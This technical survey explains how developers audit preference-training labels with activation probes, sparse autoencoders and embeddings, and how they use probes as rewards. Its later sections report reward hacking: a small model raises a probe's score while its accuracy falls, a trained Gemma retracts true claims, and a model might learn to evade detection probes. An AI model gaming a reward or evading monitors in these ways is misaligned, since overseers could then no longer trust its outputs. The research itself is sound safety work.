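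To find errors that raters share, a developer needs a signal that doesn't come from the dataset's own labels. Activations can provide one, because the developer chooses what to look for in them. A response that complies with a harmful request and one that refuses it produce different activations, whichever one the rater preferred. If the developer knows which direction in the activations corresponds to harmful compliance, they can flag for checking any pair whose chosen response lies further in that direction than its rejected one.

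### Tracing a behaviour back to its training pairs

Xiao and Aranguri used this idea to find the pairs that had taught OLMo 2 7B to comply with harmful requests that include a formatting instruction. In one example, the user asks for a message spreading false information about a competitor, in no more than 50 words. The model always refused this request before DPO and complied in 95% of attempts afterward, but it still refused every time if the user left out the word limit.

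The method starts with a vector for the behaviour. For a prompt p, take the model's response before DPO, which is a refusal, and its response after DPO, which complies. Run both through the model as it was before DPO, and write ā for the average activations over the tokens of a response at one layer. The behaviour vector is the difference, and each pair's vector, introduced earlier, has the same form:

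$$v_{\text{behaviour}} = \bar a(p, r_{\text{after}}) - \bar a(p, r_{\text{before}}), \qquad v_{\text{pair}} = \bar a(p', r_{\text{chosen}}) - \bar a(p', r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Here p′ is the pair's own prompt. The pair's score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\text{score} = \frac{v_{\text{behaviour}} \cdot v_{\text{pair}}}{\lVert v_{\text{behaviour}}\rVert\,\lVert v_{\text{pair}}\rVert}$$

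With only two activations, a behaviour vector of (1, 2) and a pair vector of (3, 1) would give a score of 5 / (2.24 × 3.16), or 0.71. Swapping the pair's label reverses its vector and changes the score to −0.71. Pairs with high scores push the model towards the behaviour, and those with very negative scores push it away.

A behaviour vector computed from one prompt would be noisy, so Xiao and Aranguri averaged over 150 prompts. They used Grok, a language model from xAI, to write 8,000 harmful requests. They then sampled 100 responses to each request, with and without a formatting instruction, from the model before and after DPO. They kept the 150 requests that led to harmful responses only from the model after DPO, and only when the formatting instruction was present.

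They then checked that the average vector, which serves as the probe, captures this particular behaviour. Adding it to the pre-DPO model's activations raised compliance with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction from 0% to 29%, but had very little effect on compliance with harmful requests that didn't. A vector that represented only harmfulness in general should have affected both kinds of request.

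### Removing and swapping the flagged pairs

The researchers ranked all 378,341 pairs, edited the top-ranked ones and repeated the DPO training from the same starting point. They compared the probe with two other ranking methods. The first used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to rate the toxicity of each response, and ranked pairs by the difference between the ratings of the chosen and rejected responses. The second, a gradient method called LESS, estimated how training on each pair would change the model's weights, and ranked pairs by how closely this change matched the change from training on examples of the bad behaviour.

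The table shows the percentage of harmful responses to 120 real user requests of the problematic kind. Retraining on the unedited data gave 7.63%.

| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 | Cost of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 | – |
| Probe | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 | $30 |
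| Gradient method | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 | $320 |
| Language-model judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 | $500 |

The probe gave the lowest rates of harmful responses, but only with edits to 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the dataset. Removing those pairs cut the rate by 63%, and swapping their labels cut it by 78%.

Swapping 30,000 labels at random cut harmful responses by 35%, so a good part of the 78% reduction from swapping the probe's picks doesn't depend on which pairs it picked. DPO taught the model to comply, and reversed labels probably weaken everything that DPO teaches. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, supports this. It rose from 53.8% to 72.5% with DPO and fell back to about 68% after 30,000 swaps, whether the pairs were picked by the probe or at random. Removing random pairs had little effect on harmful responses, so the 63%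 reduction from removing the probe's picks is better evidence that the probe found the right pairs. Removing those pairs also didn't lower the GSM8K score.

Smaller numbers of swaps gave odd results. Swapping the labels on the probe's top 12,000 pairs left the rate at 6.33%, while removing those pairs lowered it to 3.30%. Swapping a wrong label should help more than removing the pair, because it also adds a correct example. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the model needs a minimum number of corrected pairs to overcome the noise. Differences between training runs may also contribute. The three random removals alone ranged from 6.67% to 8.18%. The published margins of error don't cover differences between runs, because they come from resampling the test prompts.

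The top of the list matters most to a developer who wants people to check the flagged labels, because reviewing 3,000 pairs is feasible but reviewing 30,000 usually isn't. The judge did better than the probe at the top of the list. Removing the judge's top 3,000 pairs lowered the rate to 3.48%, while removing the probe's top 3,000 lowered it to 5.13%.

The $30 covers only the ranking, not building the probe. To build it, GPT-5-mini had to score 3.2 million responses for toxicity. The dataset has only about 757,000 responses, and scoring those cost $500. The probe may therefore have cost more in total than the judge, although a developer could probably build one from fewer samples and could reuse it on a new dataset for the same model.

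### What the probe's ranking means

A high score means that the pair teaches compliance, not necessarily that its label is wrong. Xiao and Aranguri published summaries of the five highest-ranked pairs, and in all of them the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. Some of these labels look like clear mistakes if the model is supposed to refuse explicit content about real people. In another pair, the user requested a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, which many people would consider acceptable satire.

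The probe also ranks a pair that is probably mislabelled among those least in need of attention. The user asked for a sarcastic critique of the inconsistencies in a children's television programme. The chosen response refused on the grounds that sarcasm isn't productive, and the rejected one wrote the critique. The researchers didn't have people relabel a sample of the 30,000 flagged pairs, so nobody knows how many of those labels were wrong, or whether it was more than half, as it would have to be for reversing them to reduce errors.

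The biggest limitation is that the probe can only be built after a trained model has shown the problem. Xiao and Aranguri had already noticed the behaviour in a finished model, and they needed that model's harmful responses to build the vector. An audit of this kind can therefore fix the problem only when the model is retrained.

They also tried to find bad behaviour without knowing what to look for. They computed a behaviour vector for each prompt in a random set of user prompts, compared these with the vectors of random training pairs, and grouped prompts and pairs with similar scores. One group contained harmful requests that the model had started to answer, alongside training pairs that rewarded compliance. Other groups reflected harmless changes, such as bold headings and longer greetings. A person still had to read the groups and decide which were worrying, and the researchers don't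 claim that this method would have led them to the formatting trigger.

A developer who can name a problem in advance can look for it without waiting for it to appear. The method builds on earlier work that found directions for traits such as sycophancy. A falsehood probe, which researchers have also tried as a lie detector during labelling, could be used the same way. But no such direction will find a misclick, such as the rater's choice of board games over a list of new date ideas, because the mistake has no behaviour of its own to trace.

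It is also unclear how well the results carry over to human raters. The rater was GPT-4o, which graded responses from twenty language models against a rubric. The highest-graded response became the chosen one, and one picked at random from the others became the rejected one. A single grader applying one rubric may repeat the same kind of mistake thousands of times, which would make it easier to trace with one vector than the mixed errors of many people.

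The errors also came disproportionately from a few models. Xiao and Aranguri counted how often each model's chosen responses appeared in the top 3,000, then dropped every pair involving the four worst models. With the probe's ranking, the rate of harmful responses fell to 2.33%. A variant that compared each pair with all 150 behaviour vectors separately and kept the highest score lowered it to 1.17%. The four worst models differed by ranking method, and all the deletions worked fairly well, so part of the benefit may have come from removing so much data.

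### Naming the patterns in a dataset

Movva and colleagues look for the preferences behind the labels without deciding in advance which ones to test. They embed each response and subtract one embedding from the other in each pair. They train a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, about four of which are active for any one pair. A feature is positive when the first response has more of some quality and negative when the second has more.

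A language model then reads five pairs with large values for a feature and describes how the responses differ, for example "uses emojis". To check the description, another model applies it to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results match the feature's actual values better than chance.

The last step estimates how much each feature affects the label:

$$P(\text{first response preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

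Here z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count. Including ℓ keeps a feature from appearing to matter just because it tends to come with longer responses.

In seven datasets, the features captured on average 67% of what a reward model could predict about the labels beyond chance, so a reader can see most of what the raters responded to. The same quality can have opposite effects in different datasets. In the LMArena data, refusing a request lowers a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect of any feature. In HH-RLHF, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowers it by 14 points.

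To test whether this could guide an audit, the researchers reversed the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the feature for refusals was strongest. They trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on the relabelled data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Accuracy on the safety questions, where guessing would give 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Scores on other subjects, such as maths and following instructions, didn't change significantly.

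A model that scores 8.9%, far worse than guessing, has learned the users' preference very well, and auditing the labels with it would have flagged the wrong ones. Reaching 46.2%, which is still low, took only 1,000 changed labels, far fewer than the 30,000 swaps in the OLMo experiment. Choosing the pairs with the strongest values probably helped. The researchers confirmed that in these pairs one response correctly refuses a toxic request, whereas a milder value might mark an unnecessary refusal that users were right to reject.

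Once each feature has a name, a person can judge whether a preference is a mistake, though this can be difficult. In Community Alignment, another of the datasets, mentioning environmental sustainability lowers a response's chance of winning by 34 points. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts, so the raters were right to reject the responses. A developer who hadn't read the examples might conclude that the raters were hostile to environmental concerns and reverse the labels, even though three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Even with the correct labels, a model might learn to avoid mentioning sustainability where it does matter.

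This method uses embeddings from a separate OpenAI model, not activations from the model the developer is training, and an open embedding model gave similar features. A developer can therefore run the analysis before training anything. However, embeddings mostly capture topic, tone and style. Movva and colleagues consider them unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct, and they removed questions with objective answers from their datasets. If a rater chose a persuasive defence of the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, these features probably wouldn't reveal the error.

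A language model's own activations may do better at catching confident falsehoods. *SparseRM* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Of the ten features that best separated preferred from rejected answers, four related to judging whether a statement is correct, including one described as "WRONG, untrue remarks". This is a small sample from one layer of one model, but it suggests that activations can contain the information needed to catch such falsehoods.

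### Probes that predict the preferred response

A developer who wants to check a dataset for all kinds of errors can fit a probe directly to the preference labels. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version. For each pair, the method subtracts the rejected response's last-token activations from the chosen response's. It then fits a logistic classifier to the differences from all the pairs. The training data includes each difference twice, once unchanged with the label 1 and once with its sign reversed and the label 0. Otherwise, the classifier could succeed by always predicting 1.

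Such probes are often more accurate than asking the model directly. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed a model two responses followed by a sentence naming the better one. They ran each prompt twice, ending the sentence with "Choice 1" and then with "Choice 2", and gave the probe the difference in activations. Because the rest of the prompt is the same, this difference should mainly reflect which ending fits the model's own judgement. On datasets of text quality and common-sense reasoning, with models from 0.5 to 123 billion parameters, a probe fitted to labelled examples agreed with human judgements more often than the model's direct answers did.

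They also built a probe without any labels, using the direction along which the differences varied most. It beat direct answers in all but one case. This approach is attractive for an audit because a probe built without the dataset's labels can't learn errors from them. However, all the models had already been through preference training, so they may have learned raters' shared mistakes during that training.

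A good judge isn't necessarily good enough to overrule a rater. Reversing every label that a probe disputes amounts to replacing all the labels with the probe's, so it reduces errors only if the probe is right more often than the raters are. A developer doesn't know how often either is right, but can measure how often they agree. Let q be the share of wrong labels and a the probability that the probe picks the better response, and suppose that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

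$$P(\text{probe agrees with label}) = a(1-q) + (1-a)q$$

Two independent raters would agree with probability (1 − q)² + q², which is the same expression with a = 1 − q. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, the probe's agreement with the labels rises with a. So the probe is more accurate than a rater only if it agrees with the labels more often than raters agree with each other.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* describes probes fitted to 500 labelled pairs and then used to label up to 50,000 more. On HH-RLHF, the probes matched the human label in 58% to 62% of pairs, slightly below the rate at which human raters agree with each other, about 63%. They matched the existing labels in 60% to 63% of UltraFeedback pairs and 75% to 80% of Nectar pairs, but language models supplied the labels in those two datasets.

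Restricting the reversals to the probe's most confident judgements hardly improved precision. The probe's mistakes on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback were concentrated in pairs whose responses were similar in length, which tend to be the most subjective. A manual check of its most confident mistakes found no pattern that a developer could filter out.

The study also used DPO to train models on a probe's labels for HH-RLHF. With a probe fitted to 500 labels, these models did about as well as models trained on 1,000 to 2,500 real labels. They lost 61% to 67% of comparisons against models trained on all 50,000 original labels. A probe is therefore useful to someone who has only 500 labels, but a developer with 50,000 human labels shouldn't replace them with a probe's.

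The probe's labels seemed to do much better with IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed score gap instead of an ever larger one. In a small test with human judges, an IPO model trained on the probe's labels beat one trained on the original labels 76% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because on Nectar and UltraFeedback, IPO models trained on random labels won more often than those trained on the probe's labels in all ten comparisons. Random labels can't be more accurate than the probe's, so the training itself probably made the models worse, and a model may have done well simply by learning less from it.

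The choice of model also matters when raters' tastes differ. The same study looked at PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries, grouped by location and age. After a model's initial training on text, its average activations differed clearly between chosen and rejected responses. This difference shrank or disappeared after the developers' fine-tuning and preference training. An audit that uses the finished model may therefore mistake a legitimate minority preference for an error.

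### Length and other shortcuts

The test above assumes that the probe's errors are independent of the raters' errors. But a probe fitted to raters' labels may learn their shortcuts, such as a preference for longer answers. It will then agree with the labels more often without being more accurate, and the labels it contradicts will include those of careful raters who chose a better, shorter response.

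Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, measured how much of a probe's success comes from such shortcuts. They fitted probes to the activations of 50 open models acting as judges. One benchmark was the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse response looks better on the surface. The models' own verdicts, averaged over both orders of the responses, were right in only 45.6% of cases, while the probes were right in 84.6%.

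Always preferring the shorter response would have been right in about 80% of cases. To see what else the probes had learned, the researchers removed the part of the activations that could be predicted from nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, before fitting the probes. Accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes fitted to shuffled labels. Roughly half of the probes' advantage over guessing remained. The activations do contain information about quality, but a probe's accuracy before this correction can greatly overstate how much.

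The table compares six of their eight benchmarks. The first column shows how well a classifier can predict the human label from the responses' lengths alone.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Model's verdict | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68% | 91% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 46% | 85% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 70% | 76% |
| Arena | 59% | 62% | 63% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 55% | 55% |
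| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58% | 56% |

The probes beat the verdicts by a wide margin where response length predicts the label, and hardly at all elsewhere. On RewardBench 2, length alone was more accurate than the probe. On HH-RLHF, the probe did slightly worse than asking the model twice, once with the responses in each order. Noisy labels limit how well any method can score on HH-RLHF, but the result is still discouraging for audits because much of the work on finding wrong labels has used that dataset. The probes also had no advantage when Mukherjee and Sitaram tested models that scored one response at a time, with no second response to compare lengths with.

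A developer can run the length test before fitting any probe, using only the labels and word counts. A high result is a warning, but it doesn't show whether the raters were wrong. Longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more of what the user asked for, and in those cases subtracting the effect of length removes real information along with the shortcut. Instead of deciding in advance whether to subtract it, the developer can fit one probe with the effect of length included and one with it removed, then have a person review the pairs on which the two probes disagree.

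Mukherjee and Sitaram also trained small models with DPO on labels from the judges' verdicts, the probes and people. On LLMBar with the smallest model, accuracy on held-out pairs was 46% with the judges' labels, 79% with the probes' and 83% with the human ones. In all five comparisons, the probes' labels did at least as well as the judges', and the human labels did best. Like the label-propagation experiments, this tests a probe as a replacement for raters. Neither study measured how many wrong human labels a probe would catch, which is the figure needed for an audit.

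A developer also can't count on a probe trained on other data. Maiya and colleagues report that their probes still worked well when the type of text changed, but when Mukherjee and Sitaram applied probes from one benchmark to another without new labels, accuracy fell by 29 percentage points. The probes may have learned a shortcut, since one that favours short answers on LLMBar will do badly wherever the longer answer is better. It seems safest to check a few hundred pairs carefully from the dataset being audited, fit the probe to some of them, and use the rest to measure how many of its flags are correct.

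## Rewarding a model directly from its own internals

Unlike a corrected dataset, an internal reward can score the new responses that a model writes as training changes it. It also takes little compute, because the probe adds one small calculation to activations that a model already computes when it processes text. The labels needed to fit the probe can be cheap. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses a probe to check responses against a list of criteria, the labels for the reward probe cost about $2.43.

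A probe's reward also varies by degree. In many forms of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times and learns from how each attempt compares with the average. If three attempts all fail, a pass-or-fail grade gives each one zero and the model learns nothing. Probe scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 would still favour the best attempt over the worst. This only works if the scores differ between attempts. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on training a model to write practice problems, warns that a probe can classify examples well and still give almost the same reward to everything the model currently produces.

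The best argument for an internal reward is that a falsehood probe fitted to fact-checked claims doesn't learn the systematic errors that raters share. The developer then relies on fact-checking instead of raters' preferences. Fact-checkers make mistakes too, but other people can check their work against sources.

### Training Gemma on probe scores

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Features as Rewards* to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters.

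The researchers began with about 20,000 prompts that call for long factual answers. Each of Gemma's answers contained about 65 checkable claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, extracted the claims and checked each one twice by web search. If the two checks disagreed, the researchers treated the claim as undecided. Of about 5 million claims, 65% had support and 23% did not.

The researchers then fitted four probes to Gemma's activations. The probes are small networks that learn which tokens to attend to, so they are more complex than the single directions described earlier.

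| Probe | What it reads | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Each token of an answer | Whether the token belongs to the same claim as the one before |
| Classification | One claim | Whether the claim is false |
| Correction | An attempt to correct a claim | Whether it replaces the error with something true |
| Retraction | An attempt to withdraw a claim | Whether it withdraws the part that was wrong |

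On held-out data, the classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94 and the other three had 0.88.

During training, Gemma writes an answer and the first two probes check it for false claims. If the classification probe puts the probability that a claim is false at 0.7 or higher, Gemma receives the passage again with a prompt that describes the claim as possibly hallucinated. Gemma can then maintain, correct or retract the claim. For example, the trained model retracted its citation of an invented 2018 paper on wearable electronics, writing that it didn't know the paper and that the user should check it. Before training, Gemma corrected 48% of false claims, maintained 39% and retracted 13%. Only 15% of its corrections succeeded, compared with 69% of its retractions.

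The correction and retraction probes supply the reward. An unreadable or badly formatted attempt gets −0.2, and a vague one gets zero. Otherwise, the reward is the probe's estimate of the probability that the attempt succeeded, kept between 0.1 and 0.95. Retractions are easier, so the researchers multiply the reward for them by 0.65 and adjust it during training to keep about 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. The published rules give no reward for maintaining a claim.

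The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes text written by the model being trained. The trained model can therefore raise its reward only by changing its text. If the probes read its own activations instead, training could also favour changes that alter the activations without improving the text. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* uses the same design for this reason. Even with a frozen copy, training might still favour wording that scores well without being correct.

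Training ran for 360 steps of 32,768 attempts each, nearly 12 million in total. Prasad and colleagues estimate that checking the first 300 steps with Gemini would have cost $344,064 in search fees alone, while scoring them with the probes cost about $3,818 in computing time, some 90 times less. That comparison leaves out the labels needed to build the probes. Producing them meant checking 5 million claims twice in batches of ten and grading about 660,000 corrections and retractions, which would cost roughly $58,000 at the same price per search. With the labels included, the probes cost about a sixth as much as the Gemini searches, although the developer could reuse the probes in later training runs.

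### What makes up the 58%

The system reduced hallucinations by 58% on 999 test prompts.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma before training | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model writing on its own | 15.8 | 10.0 |
| Trained model with corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35.4 |
| After subtracting the claims those corrections resolve | 7.4 | 12.5 |

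The first 10 points come from a change in the model itself. The reward scored only corrections and retractions, not ordinary answers, so this improvement is a side effect of learning to fix mistakes. The model's answers contained 63.4 claims on average after training and 63.6 before, so the improvement didn't come from saying less.

The next 35 points are a context effect. The system places each correction or retraction directly after the false claim, and the model continues from there, making fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. The model may avoid building on the original error, or the corrections may make it more careful in general. It also makes somewhat fewer claims, about 59 per answer.

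The last 12.5 points are the net direct effect of the corrections and retractions, which resolve about 3.1 false claims per answer but wrongly change or withdraw 0.9 true ones. This stage also includes best-of-32 sampling, in which the model makes 32 attempts at each flagged claim. The system takes the most common choice among maintaining, correcting and retracting, then uses the attempt with the highest probe score.

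Much of the 58% reduction in hallucinations doesn't depend on the reward. When the researchers used the probes to interrupt the original Gemma, with a single attempt per flagged claim, hallucinations fell by about 31%. Nearly 26 of those points were the context effect. Training on the reward added about 26 points, bringing the single-attempt reduction to 56.6%, and best-of-32 added little more than one point. Without the probes, the trained model would reduce hallucinations by only 10%.

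The researchers briefly tested whether the same labels could produce similar results without a probe. Early in the project, they fine-tuned Gemma directly on the data used for the correction probe, and its rate of successful corrections rose by only 2 to 4%. They also had Gemma rate its own attempts from 1 to 10. Choosing the best of 256 attempts by these ratings resolved 22% of the false claims that the probes had caught, while choosing by probe score resolved 34%. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's own ratings made it hallucinate more. The activations apparently contain information that Gemma doesn't use when it rates its own work. However, the comparison favours the probes because, unlike Gemma's ratings, they drew on more than 600,000 graded examples.

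### What the model learned besides correcting errors

About one in seven of the claims that the probes flag is true. Before training, Gemma maintained 37% of these true claims. After training, it maintained almost none. The reward explains this well. The researchers fitted the correction and retraction probes only to claims that Gemini had found unsupported, so neither probe was fitted to true claims flagged by mistake, and the model earned no reward for maintaining one. It learned to back down whenever the system challenged it. The 58% already accounts for the harm to true claims, but this behaviour is still a fault caused by the reward.

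Some retractions also went too far. The model invented details about *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real US Supreme Court tax case, and then told the user that the case didn't seem to exist. In about 3% of answers with inserted corrections, a mistake like this derailed the rest of the text. Some corrections that Gemini graded as successful only replaced an invented detail with a vague statement. For example, the model replaced a nonexistent study with the claim that numerous studies had explored the topic. This is better than a false citation, but it still doesn't give the user a source.

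General ability changed little. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. When Gemini compared whole answers from the two models, it chose the trained model's answers 51% of the time.

### Whether the probes still worked

Gemini's grades rose after training. They would have stayed flat or fallen if the model had learned to satisfy the probes without correcting its errors. Before training, single attempts resolved 17% of the false claims that the probes caught, and afterwards they resolved 52%. Gemini had also graded the probes' training data, so a systematic error in its judgement could have affected both the reward and the test. The researchers partly guarded against this by checking more than 500 examples by hand.

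They also tested whether the reward probes worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's. With best-of-32 sampling, the chosen attempts resolved about 55% of caught claims in both cases. The probes that detect false claims caught 62% of them before training and 61% after. That result is less informative because the reward never depended on those probes' scores, so training did not reward the model for evading them.

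*Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the study, concludes that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. But because of the frozen copy, the model gained nothing by changing its representations. The activations may also have barely changed. An appendix to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes other models trained only by reinforcement learning, whose activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the original models. So small a change is a weak test of whether a probe keeps working. Those models came from a different training project, and Gemma may have changed more.

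Selecting attempts by probe score also became less useful after training. Best-of-32 raised the share of caught claims that the model resolved from 17% to 31% for the original Gemma, but only from 52% to 55% for the trained model. The attempts may have become more alike, or training may already have achieved most of the improvement possible with these probes. In the second case, longer training would be more likely to exploit the probes' mistakes. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that the model might learn to evade the probes with further training, a risk that depends on how the developer uses the detector.

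### A penalty for sycophancy

A developer can also keep the reward model and use a probe to correct one of its biases. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, fitted a probe to about 400 examples of sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses. The probe reads the reward model's activations as it scores a response, and the developer subtracts the result from the reward:

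$$\hat R = R - \lambda S$$

Here R is the original reward, S is the sycophancy score and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 0.5, a flattering response with a reward of 3 and a sycophancy score of 2 gets an adjusted reward of 2. A franker response with a reward of 2.5 and a sycophancy score of −1 gets 3, so it ranks higher.

In the test, a user asked for feedback on poems and said whether they liked or disliked each one. The researchers measured how much more often the feedback became more positive when the user said they liked a poem than when they said they disliked it. They sampled up to 32 responses from OpenChat-3.5, an open language model, and chose the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more samples made the feedback more sycophantic with the original reward from UltraRM, a reward model trained partly on human preferences, but less sycophantic with the penalty.

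The penalty therefore reversed a bias in the reward without anyone relabelling the preference data. But the test measured tone, not accuracy, and some of the probe's training examples contrasted enthusiastic or harsh feedback on poems with neutral feedback, so the penalty could have worked partly by favouring blandness. The researchers also only selected among responses from an unchanged model. Reinforcement learning repeatedly updates the model to raise its score, which creates many more opportunities to reinforce responses that the probe scores wrongly.

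### When the reward rises and performance doesn't

Using an internal reward to choose among a model's outputs can show that the reward is bad, even without training on it. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports a 2026 test in a simulator with Octo-Base, a robot-control model. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features in the model's activations, some of which were associated with success in a small pilot. They then chose among possible movements by how strongly each one activated the features. The chosen movements scored much higher on this internal reward than random ones, but the robot succeeded in only one of four episodes, the same as with random choices. The original model succeeded in all four.

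Four episodes are too few to establish that the reward made the robot worse, but the test does show that a feature can be associated with success and easy to increase without being a useful goal. Goodfire's reward probes had a better basis, because the researchers fitted them to graded attempts at the task the model was learning.

Even a probe trained to recognize correct answers can fail as a reward. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford student project, trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles. The probe for correctness had an AUROC of 0.98, and using it to choose among 16 answers raised accuracy from 55% to 67%. When the probe was the only reward, its average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 over 100 steps, while the model's accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. In a second run, which started from an earlier version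 of the model, the answers filled up with phrases such as "step by step", which had accompanied correct answers in the probe's training data.

This is minor evidence because it comes from a course report on a very small model. The students also updated the copy that the probe read to the latest version of the model each round, whereas Goodfire's copy never changed. A frozen copy wouldn't necessarily have helped, though, because the exploit they identified was in the text. Multiplying the probe's score by an exact check of the arithmetic prevented the collapse, but developers mostly use preference labels for tasks that have no such check.

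## Leaving the labels as they are

A developer might do better to train on the labels unchanged, mainly because random errors largely cancel out in a big dataset and many of the labels an audit flags may not be errors. An audit also takes work and introduces mistakes of its own.

### Why random errors mostly cancel

Suppose that raters reverse a share ρ of labels at random, and that a careful rater would choose response A with probability p. The probability that the recorded label favours A is

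$$(1-\rho)\,p + \rho\,(1-p) = \tfrac12 + (1-2\rho)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

As long as fewer than half of the labels are reversed, a response is preferred in most of the recorded labels exactly when careful raters would choose it most of the time. With 30% of labels reversed, a response that careful raters would choose 90% of the time is still preferred in 66% of the recorded labels. A reward model with enough data should therefore still score the better response higher, though by a smaller gap.

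*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) tested the effect of reversing labels on four datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, with four models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The authors concluded that accuracy held up until they reversed 30 to 40% of the labels. With 30% reversed, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. These percentages understate the loss, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. A model that falls from 70% to 63% accuracy keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing.

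Later work mostly confirms the pattern. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when a quarter of the training labels were replaced with arbitrary ones, and to 75.7% when half were. An arbitrary label is right about half the time, so replacing half the labels is like reversing a quarter of them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a test with 300,000 labels, 33.6% of which differed from their noiseless versions. The predicted scaling trend still appeared, but the fit was slightly looser, perhaps because averaging out the noise takes more comparisons. Labels contain no information when half of them are reversed, and in *PaTaRM* (2025) a standard reward model fell to chance at that level.

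Accuracy measures only whether the better response scores higher, not how confident the model is. Shen and colleagues found that reversing labels pushed the models' predicted probabilities towards 50%, which was partly an improvement. On UltraFeedback, reversing 30% of the labels reduced the average mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes from 0.183 to 0.086, suggesting that the original model was overconfident.

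Large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones, so a developer can't restore the scores by multiplying them all by the same factor. With 10% of labels reversed, a gap of 1 becomes 0.78 and a gap of 5 becomes 2.1, so the reward model is much less able to distinguish a slightly worse response from a far worse one.

A model's accuracy can also stay stable while what it rewards changes. When Wu reversed 10% of labels, the smaller reward model ordered 11% of test pairs differently, although its accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. Some of those differences would probably occur between any two training runs. The correlation between a response's score and its length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed.

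Wu then used each reward model to choose the best of up to 64 responses, and graded the chosen responses with the model trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing this way shrank as the share of reversed labels grew, and disappeared at 50%. Even then, the reward model's own scores kept rising as the number of responses to choose from increased, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen what looked like progress.

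### Correcting for a known error rate

A developer who knows the error rate can undo the shrinkage without identifying a single wrong label. Write e for the rate and L(a, b) for the DPO loss when a is the chosen response and b the rejected one. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace this loss with

$$\hat L(\text{chosen},\text{rejected}) = \frac{(1-e)\,L(\text{chosen},\text{rejected}) - e\,L(\text{rejected},\text{chosen})}{1-2e}$$

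To see why this works, let A be the better response. The label is correct with probability 1 − e and reversed with probability e, so the expected loss is

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[\hat L] &= \frac{(1-e)\big[(1-e)L(A,B) - e\,L(B,A)\big] + e\big[(1-e)L(B,A) - e\,L(A,B)\big]}{1-2e}\\[4pt]
&= \frac{\big[(1-e)^2 - e^2\big]\,L(A,B)}{1-2e}\\[4pt]
&= L(A,B)
\end{aligned}$$

The L(B, A) terms cancel, and (1 − e)² − e² equals 1 − 2e, so on average the developer is training on the clean loss. For example, with an error rate of 10% and a gap of 2 in favour of the better response, a correct label has a loss of −0.12 and a reversed one has a loss of 2.38. Their weighted average is 0.13, the same as the ordinary DPO loss for a correct label.

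Label smoothing adds the second term instead of subtracting it, which has the opposite effect on the gaps. If a tenth of the labels on clear-cut pairs are backwards, ordinary DPO stops widening the gap at 2.2 and label smoothing stops at 1.5. Robust DPO keeps widening it, as ordinary DPO would with clean labels. It does this by pushing harder on every pair, including the mislabelled ones, and relies on most labels being correct.

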